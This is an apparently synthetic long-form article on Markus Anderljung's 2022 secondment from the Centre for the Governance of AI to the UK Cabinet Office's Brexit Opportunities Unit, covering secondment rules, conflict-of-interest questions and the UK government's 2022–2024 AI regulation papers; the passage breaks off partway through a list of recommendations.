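# Markus Anderljung's secondment to the UK Cabinet Office and GovAI's part in early UK AI policy

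## Who was lent to whom, and what the UK was deciding in 2022

In 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research institute, lent its researcher Markus Anderljung to the UK Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. His job was to advise on how Britain should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). His biography on GovAI's website, *Markus Anderljung*, records the loan and what he advised on, and the year comes from his own writing at the time.

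### How a secondment works

The British civil service calls this kind of loan a secondment. The UK government's *Civil Service Management Code* (2015), which sets rules for departments as employers, defines it as a voluntary, temporary move into or out of the civil service that does not change the person's employment status. Someone seconded from outside therefore keeps the same employer. The department, the employer and the secondee negotiate the terms.

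The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement* combines guidance for managers with a template contract and contains most of the practical detail. The home organisation usually keeps the person on its payroll, deducts tax, pays into the pension, continues performance reviews and bills the department for the salary. Departments do not normally cover bonuses, and they pay VAT on the invoice. A manager in the department gives day-to-day instructions. During the secondment, the secondee does no work for the home organisation except what the parties agree in writing, such as staff training or a little handover work in the first weeks. The secondee also cannot make commitments on the department's behalf without written approval.

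On those terms, GovAI would have kept paying Anderljung, the Cabinet Office would have refunded most of the cost, and his research for GovAI would have more or less stopped. The terms of his loan may have differed in places from these defaults, because departments normally accept the home organisation's own form of contract if it protects their interests.

A secondee who signs the template agrees to follow the Civil Service Code, the Official Secrets Acts (which make it a crime to leak certain government information) and the department's own rules on conduct and security. The duty of confidentiality continues after the loan ends, when the secondee must also hand back every document received or written in the job and delete the electronic copies. The Business Appointment Rules, which govern the work people take on after leaving government, can restrict what the secondee does next. Neither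 the home organisation nor the department may ask the secondee for the other's confidential information. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026), written for technology specialists, lists much the same rules and adds the Seven Principles of Public Life, the general standards for anyone in public office.

One clause of the template allows the department to disclose the secondee's name and employer, the nature of the work and the sums it has paid if a member of parliament or a member of the public asks. All parties consent to this in advance. Confidentiality therefore applies much more to the papers and advice than to the existence of the secondment.

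The requirement to be impartial comes from the Civil Service Code, whose other values are honesty, integrity and objectivity. Under the Code, an impartial official judges each case on its merits and serves governments of different parties equally well. Kate Owen, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, an explainer from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, describes everyone appointed without open competition as a civil servant bound by the Code. Under the secondment guidance, however, a secondee is still employed by someone else. In practice the Code applies either way, because the template attaches it to the contract.

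Conflict of interest is probably the more pressing matter for a researcher with published opinions about AI policy. Under the template, whoever notices an actual or potential conflict must tell the other parties in writing, and the secondment ends if the parties cannot manage the conflict.

### Why departments borrow people

By law, the civil service must recruit on merit after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* allow ten exceptions, one of which lets a department take a secondee for up to two years without a competition. The Commission must approve any longer stay, and any salary at the level of senior management (£88,000 and above in March 2018). A department can advertise a secondment, or it can approach a person with very specialised skills and ask their employer to agree.

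Departments use these exceptions when they need a skill for a short time or cannot hire people who have it. Owen gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit. A secondment avoids some of that difficulty because the specialist does not have to leave a job or accept a civil service contract. The home organisation also gains, because its employee returns with government contacts and knowledge of how government makes decisions. That gain is part of the reason for having rules on conflicts of interest and later employment.

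Ministers also wanted more secondments. In June 2021 the prime minister and the head of the civil service signed the UK government's *Declaration on Government Reform* (2021), which included a plan to increase them. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, found that the government had completed only eight of the 30 actions promised in the Declaration by the start of April 2022. The work on secondments was among those running late. Anderljung's loan fits the policy of increasing secondments, but no evidence links it to the Declaration specifically.

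### GovAI and Anderljung before the loan

GovAI, which traces its origin to Yale University in 2016, now calls itself one of the first think tanks on AI policy (GovAI, 2026). By 2020 it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects. Its annual report for that year listed nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Most of their work that year was academic, on subjects from Chinese AI policy to the ethics requirements of machine-learning conferences.

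According to the 2020 report, Anderljung and his colleague Stefan Torges, with the rest of the team, wrote GovAI's reply to the European Commission's consultation on AI, an early stage in the making of the EU's AI Act. They concentrated on the Commission's proposed "ecosystem of trust", the part of its plans concerned with safety and rights. Anderljung had therefore worked through the EU's plans two years before he advised the British government on AI rules. British ministers compared their own approach with the EU's more often than with any other jurisdiction's.

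GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Ben Garfinkel, who became acting director when Dafoe became president, described the change in GovAI's January 2022 annual report. The institute adopted a non-profit structure, with the Centre for Effective Altruism as its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a project's legal and financial administration. The sponsor may therefore have been Anderljung's formal employer when the Cabinet Office arranged his secondment, but that is an inference from the structure. GovAI also raised $3.8 million for the years ahead.

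Garfinkel's account of the move mostly covers GovAI's freedom to hire, raise money and start programmes, and what it might do with that freedom. One plan was to explore expanding its "policy development work" and help close the gap between AI governance research and actual policy. The report doesn't mention a secondment, planned or under way, though lending a senior staff member to a government would be an obvious way to help close that gap.

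GovAI's funding is relevant to whether it had a conflict of interest. Its named funders included Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. When a reader asked about another donor, GovAI said the donor was a non-profit funded from outside the AI industry and wished to stay anonymous. On this evidence, GovAI was not a business that stood to profit from lighter AI rules, but it did have views about what the rules should be, and its funders cared about the subject.

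Anderljung had held several posts by then. Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*, a biography on an American website about law and national security, lists him as a former senior consultant at the accounting and consulting firm EY Sweden and a former deputy director of GovAI. *Markus Anderljung*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also lists the deputy directorship, but neither biography dates it. The 2020 annual report lists him as the contact for people who wanted to work at GovAI. The January 2022 report lists him as Head of Policy, and in it Garfinkel credits him and two colleagues with much of the work of leaving Oxford.

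In 2021 he also co-authored a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers about the ethics and governance of their field, and a review of the legal powers the US government could use to shape AI. He contributed to the AI chapter of a British report on extreme risks as well. He had studied regulation and helped to run an organisation, but the posts Lawfare lists from before his secondment were in consulting and research, with none in government.

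### Who in government handled AI

The main responsibility for AI policy lay outside the Cabinet Office, with the Office for AI, a team shared by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, records that all three bodies are named on the 2021 National AI Strategy. By 2022, the Office for AI was leading the work to decide whether existing regulators could each deal with AI in their own field or whether Britain needed rules that applied across all of them.

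Anderljung has said that he went to the Cabinet Office's Brexit Opportunities Unit, a team whose job was to find rules that Britain could change now that it had left the EU. The UK government's *Search for head of the new Brexit Opportunities Unit begins* (2021), a press release of 16 June, describes the unit as already existing and working for Lord Frost, the cabinet minister in charge of making use of Brexit. The unit was to set the strategy for the government's approach to regulation, review and reform existing rules, and support the scrutiny and introduction of new ones. The government also announced that it would staff the unit with experts from inside and outside government, a description that fits a secondee from a research institute well.

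The Institute for Government's *What 'benefits of Brexit' does the government claim?* dates the unit's creation to September 2021, but cites the June press release for this. June is the safer date, although the unit may well not have started work until the autumn.

Frost resigned in December 2021, and nobody held the brief until February 2022, when Jacob Rees-Mogg became minister for Brexit opportunities and government efficiency. The Brexit Opportunities Unit had no permanent director until that spring, when Rees-Mogg appointed Chris Carr, previously the business department's director of better regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Rees-Mogg names Brexit Opportunities Unit head, 10 months after recruitment opens*. Rees-Mogg told a parliamentary committee that the unit had 31 members and was "physically in the Treasury Building, but it sits metaphysically within the Cabinet Office".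 The magazine added that the government had published little about the unit's work or structure, which partly explains why there is so little record of any one member's work.

### Why a Brexit unit would care about AI

Neither the press release nor the Institute for Government's explainer mentions AI, but the unit's interest in AI is fairly easy to infer from its remit and the politics at the time.

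The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law on AI for the whole EU, in April 2021, and the EU was still negotiating it throughout 2022. The Act would have applied in Britain if it had stayed in the EU. After leaving, Britain could copy the Act, write a different law or write none. Ritchie and colleagues describe how Boris Johnson's government, looking for economic gains from Brexit, chose a more permissive approach to technology. They quote the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, who wrote in July 2021 that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Anderljung co-wrote this history, so it is partly an insider's account, but Dowden's words come from a published government paper.

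AI also differed from most of what the unit dealt with. Much of the unit's work concerned retained EU law, the rules Britain had kept from its time as a member, and changing it meant changing rules that businesses already followed. The EU had no AI statute for Britain to inherit, so Britain could diverge simply by not adopting the EU's rules when they came.

Ministers had a further reason to look for new subjects. In January 2022 the unit published a paper on the benefits of Brexit that listed 76 achievements. The Institute for Government found that many were still policies in development, and that some, such as freeports, would have been possible inside the EU. Some prominent supporters of Brexit complained that the government had too little to show for it. AI was a young technology with no settled rules, so it seemed to offer the UK a real choice, although a limited one, since a British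 company selling AI products in the EU would have to meet EU rules there whatever the UK decided.

### Dates

The main events around the secondment, in order:

- **22 September 2021:** the government publishes the National AI Strategy.
- **7 July 2022:** Boris Johnson announces his resignation as prime minister.
- **18 July 2022:** the government publishes the policy paper "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI".
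- **6 September 2022:** Liz Truss becomes prime minister.
- **25 October 2022:** Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister.
- **30 November 2022:** the American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **29 March 2023:** the government publishes the white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation".

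## What Anderljung, GovAI and interviewers have said about the role

Anderljung made his most specific statement about the secondment in the comment thread under *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, which he posted on an online forum on 1 August 2022. The post introduced a new GovAI group that would develop policy recommendations. Two weeks earlier, the government had published its policy paper on AI regulation and was asking for feedback. A reader asked whether GovAI would respond, and how it could keep up with finance, data protection, competition and the other fields that Britain was leaving to separate regulators.

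Anderljung replied that GovAI would probably respond. He added that GovAI had already contributed, because the Brexit Opportunities Unit had borrowed him and his colleague Jonas Schuett that spring, for "a few months", to work on the same questions.

That one sentence is the source for the unit, the season and the identity of the second secondee. Schuett, who specialised in corporate governance, was also one of the two colleagues on Anderljung's new team. The timing means the two men gave their advice before the policy paper came out on 18 July, probably while officials were still drafting it. The sentence does not specify what they advised. "Input" could cover anything from a draft chapter to a few conversations, and officials may not have acted on it.

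Anderljung also conceded that GovAI would struggle to build expertise in every field the reader had listed. So he and Schuett presumably brought the unit general knowledge of AI and proposals for regulating it, more than detailed knowledge of fields such as financial regulation.

In the reply, Anderljung counted the loan as a contribution by GovAI, writing that "we've already provided input to this process". Under the standard terms, a secondee takes instructions from the department, so formally the work belonged to the Cabinet Office. People often write loosely in comment threads, and he may have meant only that GovAI's people had helped. Still, the wording matters for the debate about secondments, because critics worry that an outside body will treat a loan of staff as a way to get its views into policy.

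### His title

GovAI's biography gives Anderljung's title as "Senior AI Policy Specialist" and his subject as the UK's regulatory approach to AI. The CNAS biography has almost the same wording, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses GovAI's text word for word. Lawfare's biography gives his title as "Senior Policy Specialist". The OECD, which has him on an expert group about the future of AI, also omits "AI" from the title. Its biography doesn't mention that the role was a secondment, so a reader could take him for a former permanent official.

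These differences look like ordinary shortening. Neither version of the title is a standard civil service grade, so neither shows how senior he was or whether he managed anyone.

Organisations usually print the biography a person sends them, so it is safer to treat the five biographies as repeats of one statement by Anderljung or GovAI. The repetition is still some evidence, since the Cabinet Office could easily have contradicted a false claim that stayed on public websites for years. None of the five mentions the Brexit Opportunities Unit or gives a date.

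### How long the loan lasted

In July 2023 Anderljung was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said he had been on secondment to the Cabinet Office "for much of 2022", which sounds longer than a few months in the spring.

No source explains why the two descriptions differ, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is that both are loosely worded. By 1 August Anderljung was leading and recruiting for the new team at GovAI, so a full-time secondment could have filled at most the first seven months of 2022. If it ran from February to June, for example, "a few months" would slightly understate its length and "much of 2022" would slightly overstate it.

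He may also have worked part-time for some of the period. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026), a study of how departments use outside researchers, describes secondments as typically lasting between three months and two years, with some part-time. Anderljung could have worked in the unit full-time in the spring and for a day or two a week before or after.

Anderljung wrote in the reply that since May GovAI had answered three official requests for comment, two American and one British, and GovAI lists all three submissions on its page about him. Secondees normally set their own organisation's work aside, so if he was working on those submissions when GovAI sent them, he had either left the unit by early summer or was dividing his time.

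A second spell later in the year is the least likely explanation. In the August post, Anderljung said he was based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he would have had to advise the UK government from California, or travel, just after launching a team. Michaël Trazzi interviewed him in 2022 for the podcast *The Inside View*, which already described him as "previously seconded" to the government.

Anderljung's reply is better evidence than Rodriguez's description, because he wrote it himself within months of the secondment and she was speaking a year later. Her description still deserves some weight, because the rest of her introduction follows his usual biography so closely that he may have supplied the phrase.

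### What he has not described

The 80,000 Hours interview lasts more than two hours, and most of it concerns how governments should regulate the most capable AI models. Anderljung never describes what he did at the Cabinet Office, and Rodriguez doesn't ask. He doesn't mention his time there even when they discuss careers and he recommends the Civil Service Fast Stream (the government's graduate training scheme) to British listeners.

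A secondee's continuing duty of confidentiality may be part of the reason. But he could still have described the job in general terms, and he may simply have thought it too minor to mention. Schuett does not appear to have published an account either.

Neither man has said publicly who asked for them, whom they reported to or whether they worked on the text of the policy paper. Anderljung has not claimed that the government adopted anything he suggested.

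### The objection to borrowed staff

Nobody appears to have publicly criticised this secondment. The wider practice became controversial later, under the Labour government that took office in 2024.

Shone's (2026) investigation for the news website openDemocracy, *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, looked at outside staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now leads on AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, paid for one of its advisers, Tom Westgarth, to work at DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. According to openDemocracy, Westgarth says on his LinkedIn page that he advised the government on delivering its AI Opportunities Action Plan.

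The civil servant in the headline had led the government's AI programme. She left, returned to her old department on secondment for four months, and then became TBI's head of AI. openDemocracy reported that TBI had hired her before the secondment and called the arrangement a potential loophole in the rules against former officials lobbying their old colleagues. She said she was seconded from a different body, the Ellison Institute of Technology, to hand over her team.

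The case of Faculty, which sells AI software and consultancy, involved money more directly. The company lent DSIT an employee for four months from October 2024. Under the same government, it has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from two other ministries. Shone gives no evidence that the secondee helped to win them, but the government would not answer openDemocracy's questions about the secondee's work, which makes it hard for outsiders to rule out a connection.

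Jim Killock, who runs the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, told openDemocracy that ministers were already giving large technology companies too much. He thought Britain needed its own open-source technology and would not get it by letting staff from TBI and the Ellison Institute help write policy. The government replied that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules covered every secondee. TBI pointed out that Westgarth had announced his secondment at the time.

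Shone does not mention GovAI, and GovAI had no software to sell to ministries. The complaint about secrecy fits Anderljung's case better than the complaint about contracts. He has never hidden the secondment, but the public knows which unit he joined only because a stranger asked on a forum. The Institute for Government found that poor data make it hard even to estimate how many researchers departments have taken on secondment.

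### The case for borrowing them

The main argument on the other side is that government doesn't know enough about AI. Anderljung gave this to 80,000 Hours as a reason for young people who understand the technology to go into government. The Institute for Government argues more generally that no government can expect to produce all the expertise it needs on its own. In 2023, DSIT launched a secondment scheme, the Expert Exchange, which it likewise presented as a way to bring specialists in AI and other technologies into government.

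There is some evidence that secondments work. The Institute for Government cites an evaluation of fellowships that the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, began in 2021. Officials came to trust the researchers enough to bring them problems, and the researchers could question established ways of working. The evaluation relied on interviews, so it is stronger evidence of good working relationships than of improved policy.

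The same study lists common reasons secondments fail, including staff turnover in the host team, poor induction and mismatched expectations. These problems are more frequent in one-off secondments than in organised schemes. Anderljung's loan came before the Expert Exchange existed, and nothing connects it to any other scheme, so it was probably a one-off. The Brexit Opportunities Unit was also changing leadership at the time, but nobody has recorded whether this made the two men less useful.

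### GovAI's own conflict of interest

A reader publicly questioned GovAI's independence a few months before the secondment. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because its director, Allan Dafoe, was taking a senior job at DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and the university would not let him hold both posts. GovAI announced that he would stay on as a co-leader. The reader objected to the announcement, arguing that AI regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, so an institute co-led by a DeepMind employee had a severe conflict of interest whenever it worked on regulating AI companies. The reader later withdrew a side claim that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, but stood by the objection.

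GovAI answered that it would keep studying regulation. It said its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It promised that people would recuse themselves from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest.

GovAI later published a policy that goes further. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest must stay out of the decision, and those with a strong conflict must also not share their opinions on it. The policy lists Dafoe's two roles, at DeepMind and as chair of GovAI's advisory board, as needing careful attention. It discloses that most of GovAI's money had come from Open Philanthropy, and that other main donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. When it relaunched as an independent body, GovAI said that it did not accept funding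 from private companies.

These rules cover decisions inside GovAI. The secondment raised a further difficulty because British AI regulation could have applied to DeepMind. In the spring of 2022, two GovAI researchers were advising the government on AI regulation while GovAI's founder, Dafoe, worked for DeepMind, one of the companies with most at stake. There is no evidence that Dafoe was involved in the secondment or the advice. The standard secondment contract would have required anyone involved who saw a potential conflict to declare it in writing, but it is not public whether anyone did.

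Philanthropic money raises a different concern. Open Philanthropy funds GovAI under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and recommended another $2.5 million for it in 2024. A researcher whose salary depends on Open Philanthropy's grants may well share its priorities and take them into a government job. How much that matters depends partly on what one thinks of those priorities.

### Anderljung on revolving doors

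Anderljung discussed a closely related problem, regulatory capture, with 80,000 Hours in 2023, though he didn't apply it to himself. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He attributed it mainly to a gap in expertise. A regulator needs people who understand the industry, but most of them work in it, and those it consults or hires may bring the industry's views with them.

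He thought critics overstated the danger, but he still suggested remedies. One was to open the process to many outside groups, so that others would notice if a company pushed its own interests. Another was a cooling-off period before someone who leaves a regulator can join the industry. He suggested that a similar period might apply to people moving from industry to a regulator.

Britain already has something like the first of those gaps in its Business Appointment Rules. The Civil Service Commission has considered a case under these rules in which the former head of the Home Office wanted to take on work for TBI. Secondments fit badly with either gap, because the secondee comes straight from an employer and normally goes straight back. Anderljung's proposal, if applied strictly to AI companies, would have stopped the secondment from Faculty to DSIT. His own secondment would probably have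 been allowed because GovAI is a research institute, although its link to DeepMind makes the distinction less clear.

He also suggested giving as many requirements as possible to existing sector regulators, because an industry would find it harder to capture many regulators than one. Britain's 2022 policy paper also relied on existing regulators. Anderljung did not connect the two in the interview, and a remark from 2023 is poor evidence of what he advised in 2022.

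## What the government's own papers show

In 2018 the UK government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, reopened the question and set out three main options. The government could remove existing rules that held back innovation for no good reason. It could keep the sector-led approach and make sure regulators had enough freedom to act. Or it could add principles or rules on AI that applied in every sector, to make regulators more consistent.

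The government gave arguments for and against leaving AI to sector regulators. In favour, it wrote that most harms from AI are older harms in a new form, and that it is hard to say which part of a system counts as AI. Someone would also have to work out the details for each use, whatever the law said, and some regulators had already started. But it also warned that regulators might contradict each other, or each assume that a problem was someone else's responsibility. The debate might also narrow to data protection, because it was the best-known law that already applied across sectors. The government eventually kept the sector-led approach and added shared principles.

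The Office for AI promised to settle the matter in a white paper (a formal statement of government plans) due in early 2022. By July 2022 the target had moved to late 2022, and the government published a shorter policy paper in the meantime. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, appeared on 29 March 2023, about a year late. Britain had three prime ministers between July and March, which may explain part of the delay.

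### The 2022 policy paper

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) is 19 pages long and describes itself as "emerging thinking". It proposes that regulators address the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The risk a system poses depends on where it is used, so a rule attached to the system would be too strict in some settings and too lax in others. The department rejected a central list of risks for the same reason, and because the list would go out of date.

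The department chose to describe two characteristics of AI and let each regulator write a more detailed definition for its own field. It thought the relatively fixed definition in the EU's draft Act was too blunt, but it also saw a problem with having no definition, since courts might then write one case by case. The first characteristic is that AI is adaptive, meaning that it learns patterns from data and can reach results that its makers never programmed and cannot easily explain. The second is that it is autonomous, meaning that it can act without a person controlling each step, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. A self-driving car has both characteristics, because it learns from driving data and steers itself, and people will argue about who is liable after a crash.

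The department then proposed six principles for all regulators, based on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already agreed. Each regulator would interpret them for its own sector, including what fairness meant and whether it was relevant to a particular use. The department added that it did not intend to create an extensive new set of rights for individuals.

Regulators were to focus on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" rather than low or hypothetical risks, and to try guidance or voluntary measures first. The principles would have no legal force at first. The department did not rule out legislation, for instance to give a regulator a power it lacked, but expected to legislate only where nothing else would deal with a serious risk.

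In the paper, the department also noted that some regulators lacked people who understood AI, and it suggested secondments from industry and academia as one remedy. A few months earlier, the Brexit Opportunities Unit had taken two researchers on secondment to work on AI regulation.

### What the white paper kept and changed

By March 2023 a new ministry, DSIT, had taken over AI policy. The government kept the main structure: it would regulate AI according to its use, define it by the same two characteristics, rely on existing regulators and set principles without legal force. It cut the number of principles from six to five.

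| 2022 policy paper | 2023 white paper |
|---|---|
| Ensure that AI is used safely | Safety, security and robustness |
| Ensure that AI is technically secure and functions as designed | (part of the principle above) |
| Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Embed considerations of fairness into AI | Fairness |
| Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance | Accountability and governance |
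| Clarify routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress |

The government explained that safety and security overlapped, and that it had strengthened the principles after feedback. It isn't obvious that it strengthened the one on accountability. In 2022 the department had written that liability for what an AI system does must always rest with an identifiable person or company. In the 2023 version the government asked for clear lines of accountability, and elsewhere in the white paper it said it was too soon to decide who should be liable.

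Two additions matter more than the new wording. The first was a possible legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to show it had considered each one, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. The government expected to introduce the duty when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

The second addition was a set of central functions. In 2022 the department had proposed only light coordination, and many respondents asked for more. The government now planned to:

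- monitor whether the whole scheme worked
- help regulators apply the principles consistently
- keep a register of AI risks across the economy
- look ahead for new developments
- support innovators, including with a "sandbox" where companies could get advice from several regulators at once
- explain the rules to businesses and the public
- check that British rules worked alongside foreign ones.

Officials would do this work themselves at first. The government didn't want a new AI regulator because it thought one would confuse matters and get in the way of existing regulators.

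The white paper came out four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has a section on foundation models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and which companies can adapt to many tasks. The government decided against specific rules for these models, which it called "premature" and thought might stifle innovation and slow adoption. But it promised to make large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, a core focus of its monitoring. It also asked for views on measuring compute, the computing power used to train a model, as a way to track the largest models.

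### How the scheme would apply to a bank

The government's examples of AI risk included a biased tool for scoring borrowers. A similar case would be a British bank that uses an American developer's general-purpose language model to read loan applications and recommend which to refuse, where the model marks down applicants from some ethnic groups because of patterns it learned from its training data.

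Three regulators could act against the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, could ask whether the bank was meeting the regulator's fairness rules. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could treat the refusals as discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which requires fair use of personal data and has specific rules on automated decisions. The department pointed out in 2022 that the Information Commissioner can fine a company that breaks data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission has no power to issue fines for breaches of equality law and has to go to court.

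The white paper would mainly help by getting the three bodies to agree on what they wanted. In a fictional example about an insurer, the government expected the same three to issue joint guidance, and similar guidance would presumably help the bank. Under the principles, the bank should be able to explain its decisions, name someone accountable for them and give refused applicants a way to object. Applicants would still have to rely on existing law to object, because the scheme created no new right to do so.

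Regulators would find it much harder to act against the developer, which chose the training data, decided what to test and released the model, perhaps without considering its use in British lending. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank's lending, and a complaint about discrimination would be about the bank's decision. The Information Commissioner is a partial exception, because data protection law also covers personal data that a company uses to train AI. The Commissioner could therefore examine whether the developer used people's data lawfully, but would not have a general power to decide whether the model was safe or well tested.

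The government admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within "the remit of any single regulator". A regulator that stretched its remit to cover a model's developer could face a legal challenge, and the white paper did not extend the reach of British law abroad. If an insurer and a recruitment firm built products on the same model, their regulators might each find the same fault separately, and none would have clear authority to deal with it at its source.

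The government held back because it thought that putting too much responsibility on developers, whose models other companies could use in many ways, would hamper innovation. It also recognised that putting too much on companies like the bank could discourage them from using AI. In the meantime, existing law would determine who was responsible. In this example, most of the burden would fall on the bank, which knows far less than the developer about how the model was trained.

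### Whether the papers show GovAI's influence

The secondment fits the period when the policy paper was being drafted, but neither that paper nor the white paper names Anderljung, Jonas Schuett or GovAI. The white paper mentions a "Centre for AI Governance", but this was a proposed public body that some respondents wanted the government to create.

The absence of the two men's names proves very little, because government papers rarely credit the people who worked on them. The policy paper is signed only by the minister, Nadine Dorries, and would probably look the same whether they had drafted several pages of it or their advice had been ignored.

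The only visible link to the unit they joined is a citation. The department cited the unit's January 2022 paper, *The Benefits of Brexit*, when it wrote that Britain wanted more nimble regulation after leaving the EU. So people working on AI policy were drawing on the unit's general ideas about regulation. But the paper probably predates Anderljung's arrival, and the citation doesn't show what he advised.

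Many others were advising the government on the same question. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, convened a panel of experts to inform the government's position. On 23 February 2022 the British Academy (2022), the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, brought together scholars and officials from the Office for AI to discuss the planned white paper. After the policy paper came out, the government met 39 interested parties and received more than 130 responses.

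The AI Council, a group of outside experts, had also been advising ministers for about three years. The minutes of the AI Council (2022) for 27 September list 15 members present, most of them academics or executives, including Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind. Members from Microsoft's research lab and from Faculty, the AI company that later lent an employee to DSIT, sent apologies. Nobody from GovAI attended, but Anderljung had been back at GovAI for at least two months by then, so that doesn't show much about his part in the spring. The list does show that DeepMind could put its views to officials through its own executive, without GovAI's help.

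Similar wording is no better as evidence, as the white paper's passage on compute shows. In it, the government suggested that it might one day require companies to report models above a certain size. Anderljung had co-signed Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, which called on the government to make AI companies report training runs. He and his colleague Lennart Heim had also sent the review their own submission, *Future of Compute Review*, in August 2022. A reader comparing these documents with the white paper might well conclude that GovAI had supplied the idea.

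But the white paper's footnote at this point credits a different submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022). Its five authors came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), the University of Cambridge and the AI company Anthropic, and none was from GovAI. Two of them, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, had written a 2021 paper on why governments should monitor AI development, which the white paper also cites. Anderljung belonged to a small circle of people who shared ideas and sometimes signed the same letters. He may have helped to shape the idea in conversation, but the documents credit others.

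The timing argument is also weak, because the main elements of the 2022 policy were public before the secondment. The preference for existing regulators dates from 2018, the option of adding cross-sector principles dates from 2021, and the principles were built on the OECD's. Even if Anderljung had recommended all of this in the spring of 2022, the government could have published much the same paper without his advice.

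A later change looks closer to what GovAI would have wanted. In 2022 the department told regulators not to spend effort on hypothetical risks. In 2023 the government assigned its central risk team to watch for unlikely but very serious ones, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning threats to humanity's survival from AI that can match people across most tasks. ChatGPT's release, a change of ministers and the consultation all came between the two papers, and any of these could have caused the change.

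### Criticism and the government's answer

According to the government, most people who answered the 2022 consultation liked the general approach. Many of the complaints below also come from the government's account. Some respondents doubted that anyone could enforce principles with no legal force. Some regulators worried that they had no legal basis for applying them. Businesses complained that it was often unclear which regulator was responsible for a technology, and that finding out took time and money. Many respondents pointed out that a company selling in several countries would probably follow the strictest rules, so looser British rules would lose much of their benefit.

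The government's approach depended on regulators to carry out most of it, so their limited capacity was a serious weakness and a persistent worry. Members of the AI Council supported the approach but told officials that regulators needed the right powers, tools and skills. The government's own research found that many regulators, though not all, had gaps in technical knowledge and in understanding how businesses were using AI. It attributed these gaps mainly to recruitment, because regulators were competing for a small number of qualified people.

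There were also gaps in the law. Legal services regulators, for example, oversee only six activities, and writing a will is not one of them. An AI system could give people badly drafted wills, and no legal services regulator could intervene. The central risk team was supposed to find such gaps and suggest changes to regulators' remits, but it had no power to close them.

In February 2024, in its response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government offered regulators £10 million to build their skills and tools. This was not much to share among regulators who were competing with AI companies for staff. The government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It kept the principles without legal force and put off deciding whether to require regulators to have due regard to them.

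The government moved further on the most capable general-purpose models, setting out a case for new responsibilities on the companies that develop them. It accepted that countries would eventually need binding rules once they understood the risks better, but it still didn't propose a bill. The developer in the bank example had no new obligations, but the government no longer assumed that regulating uses would be enough. Ritchie and colleagues later described Britain's path as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's.

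As of December 2026, Britain has no general AI law and still takes a sector-led approach. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has yet to pass them. In July 2026 the government moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, where Anderljung had been seconded four years earlier. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

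## What GovAI staff wrote for and about UK policy

Anderljung and his colleagues have published a good deal of advice on British AI policy under their own names. This advice is the best evidence of what the two secondees thought about regulating AI, but they may have told the Brexit Opportunities Unit something different, or answered narrower questions there than the ones they chose to write about.

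### Before the loan

In June 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report on extreme risks. It urged the government to learn from Covid-19 and prepare for other global disasters. Anderljung contributed the AI chapter with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jade Leung, a former GovAI researcher who had moved to OpenAI.

They worried about people misusing AI, about accidents, and about slower changes to society, such as power collecting in a few companies and states. They made five recommendations and costed three of them:

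1. Build the government's own capacity to measure and foresee progress in AI (£600,000 a year).
2. Bring more AI experts into Parliament and the civil service (£1.5 million a year).
3. Keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, and press other countries to do the same.
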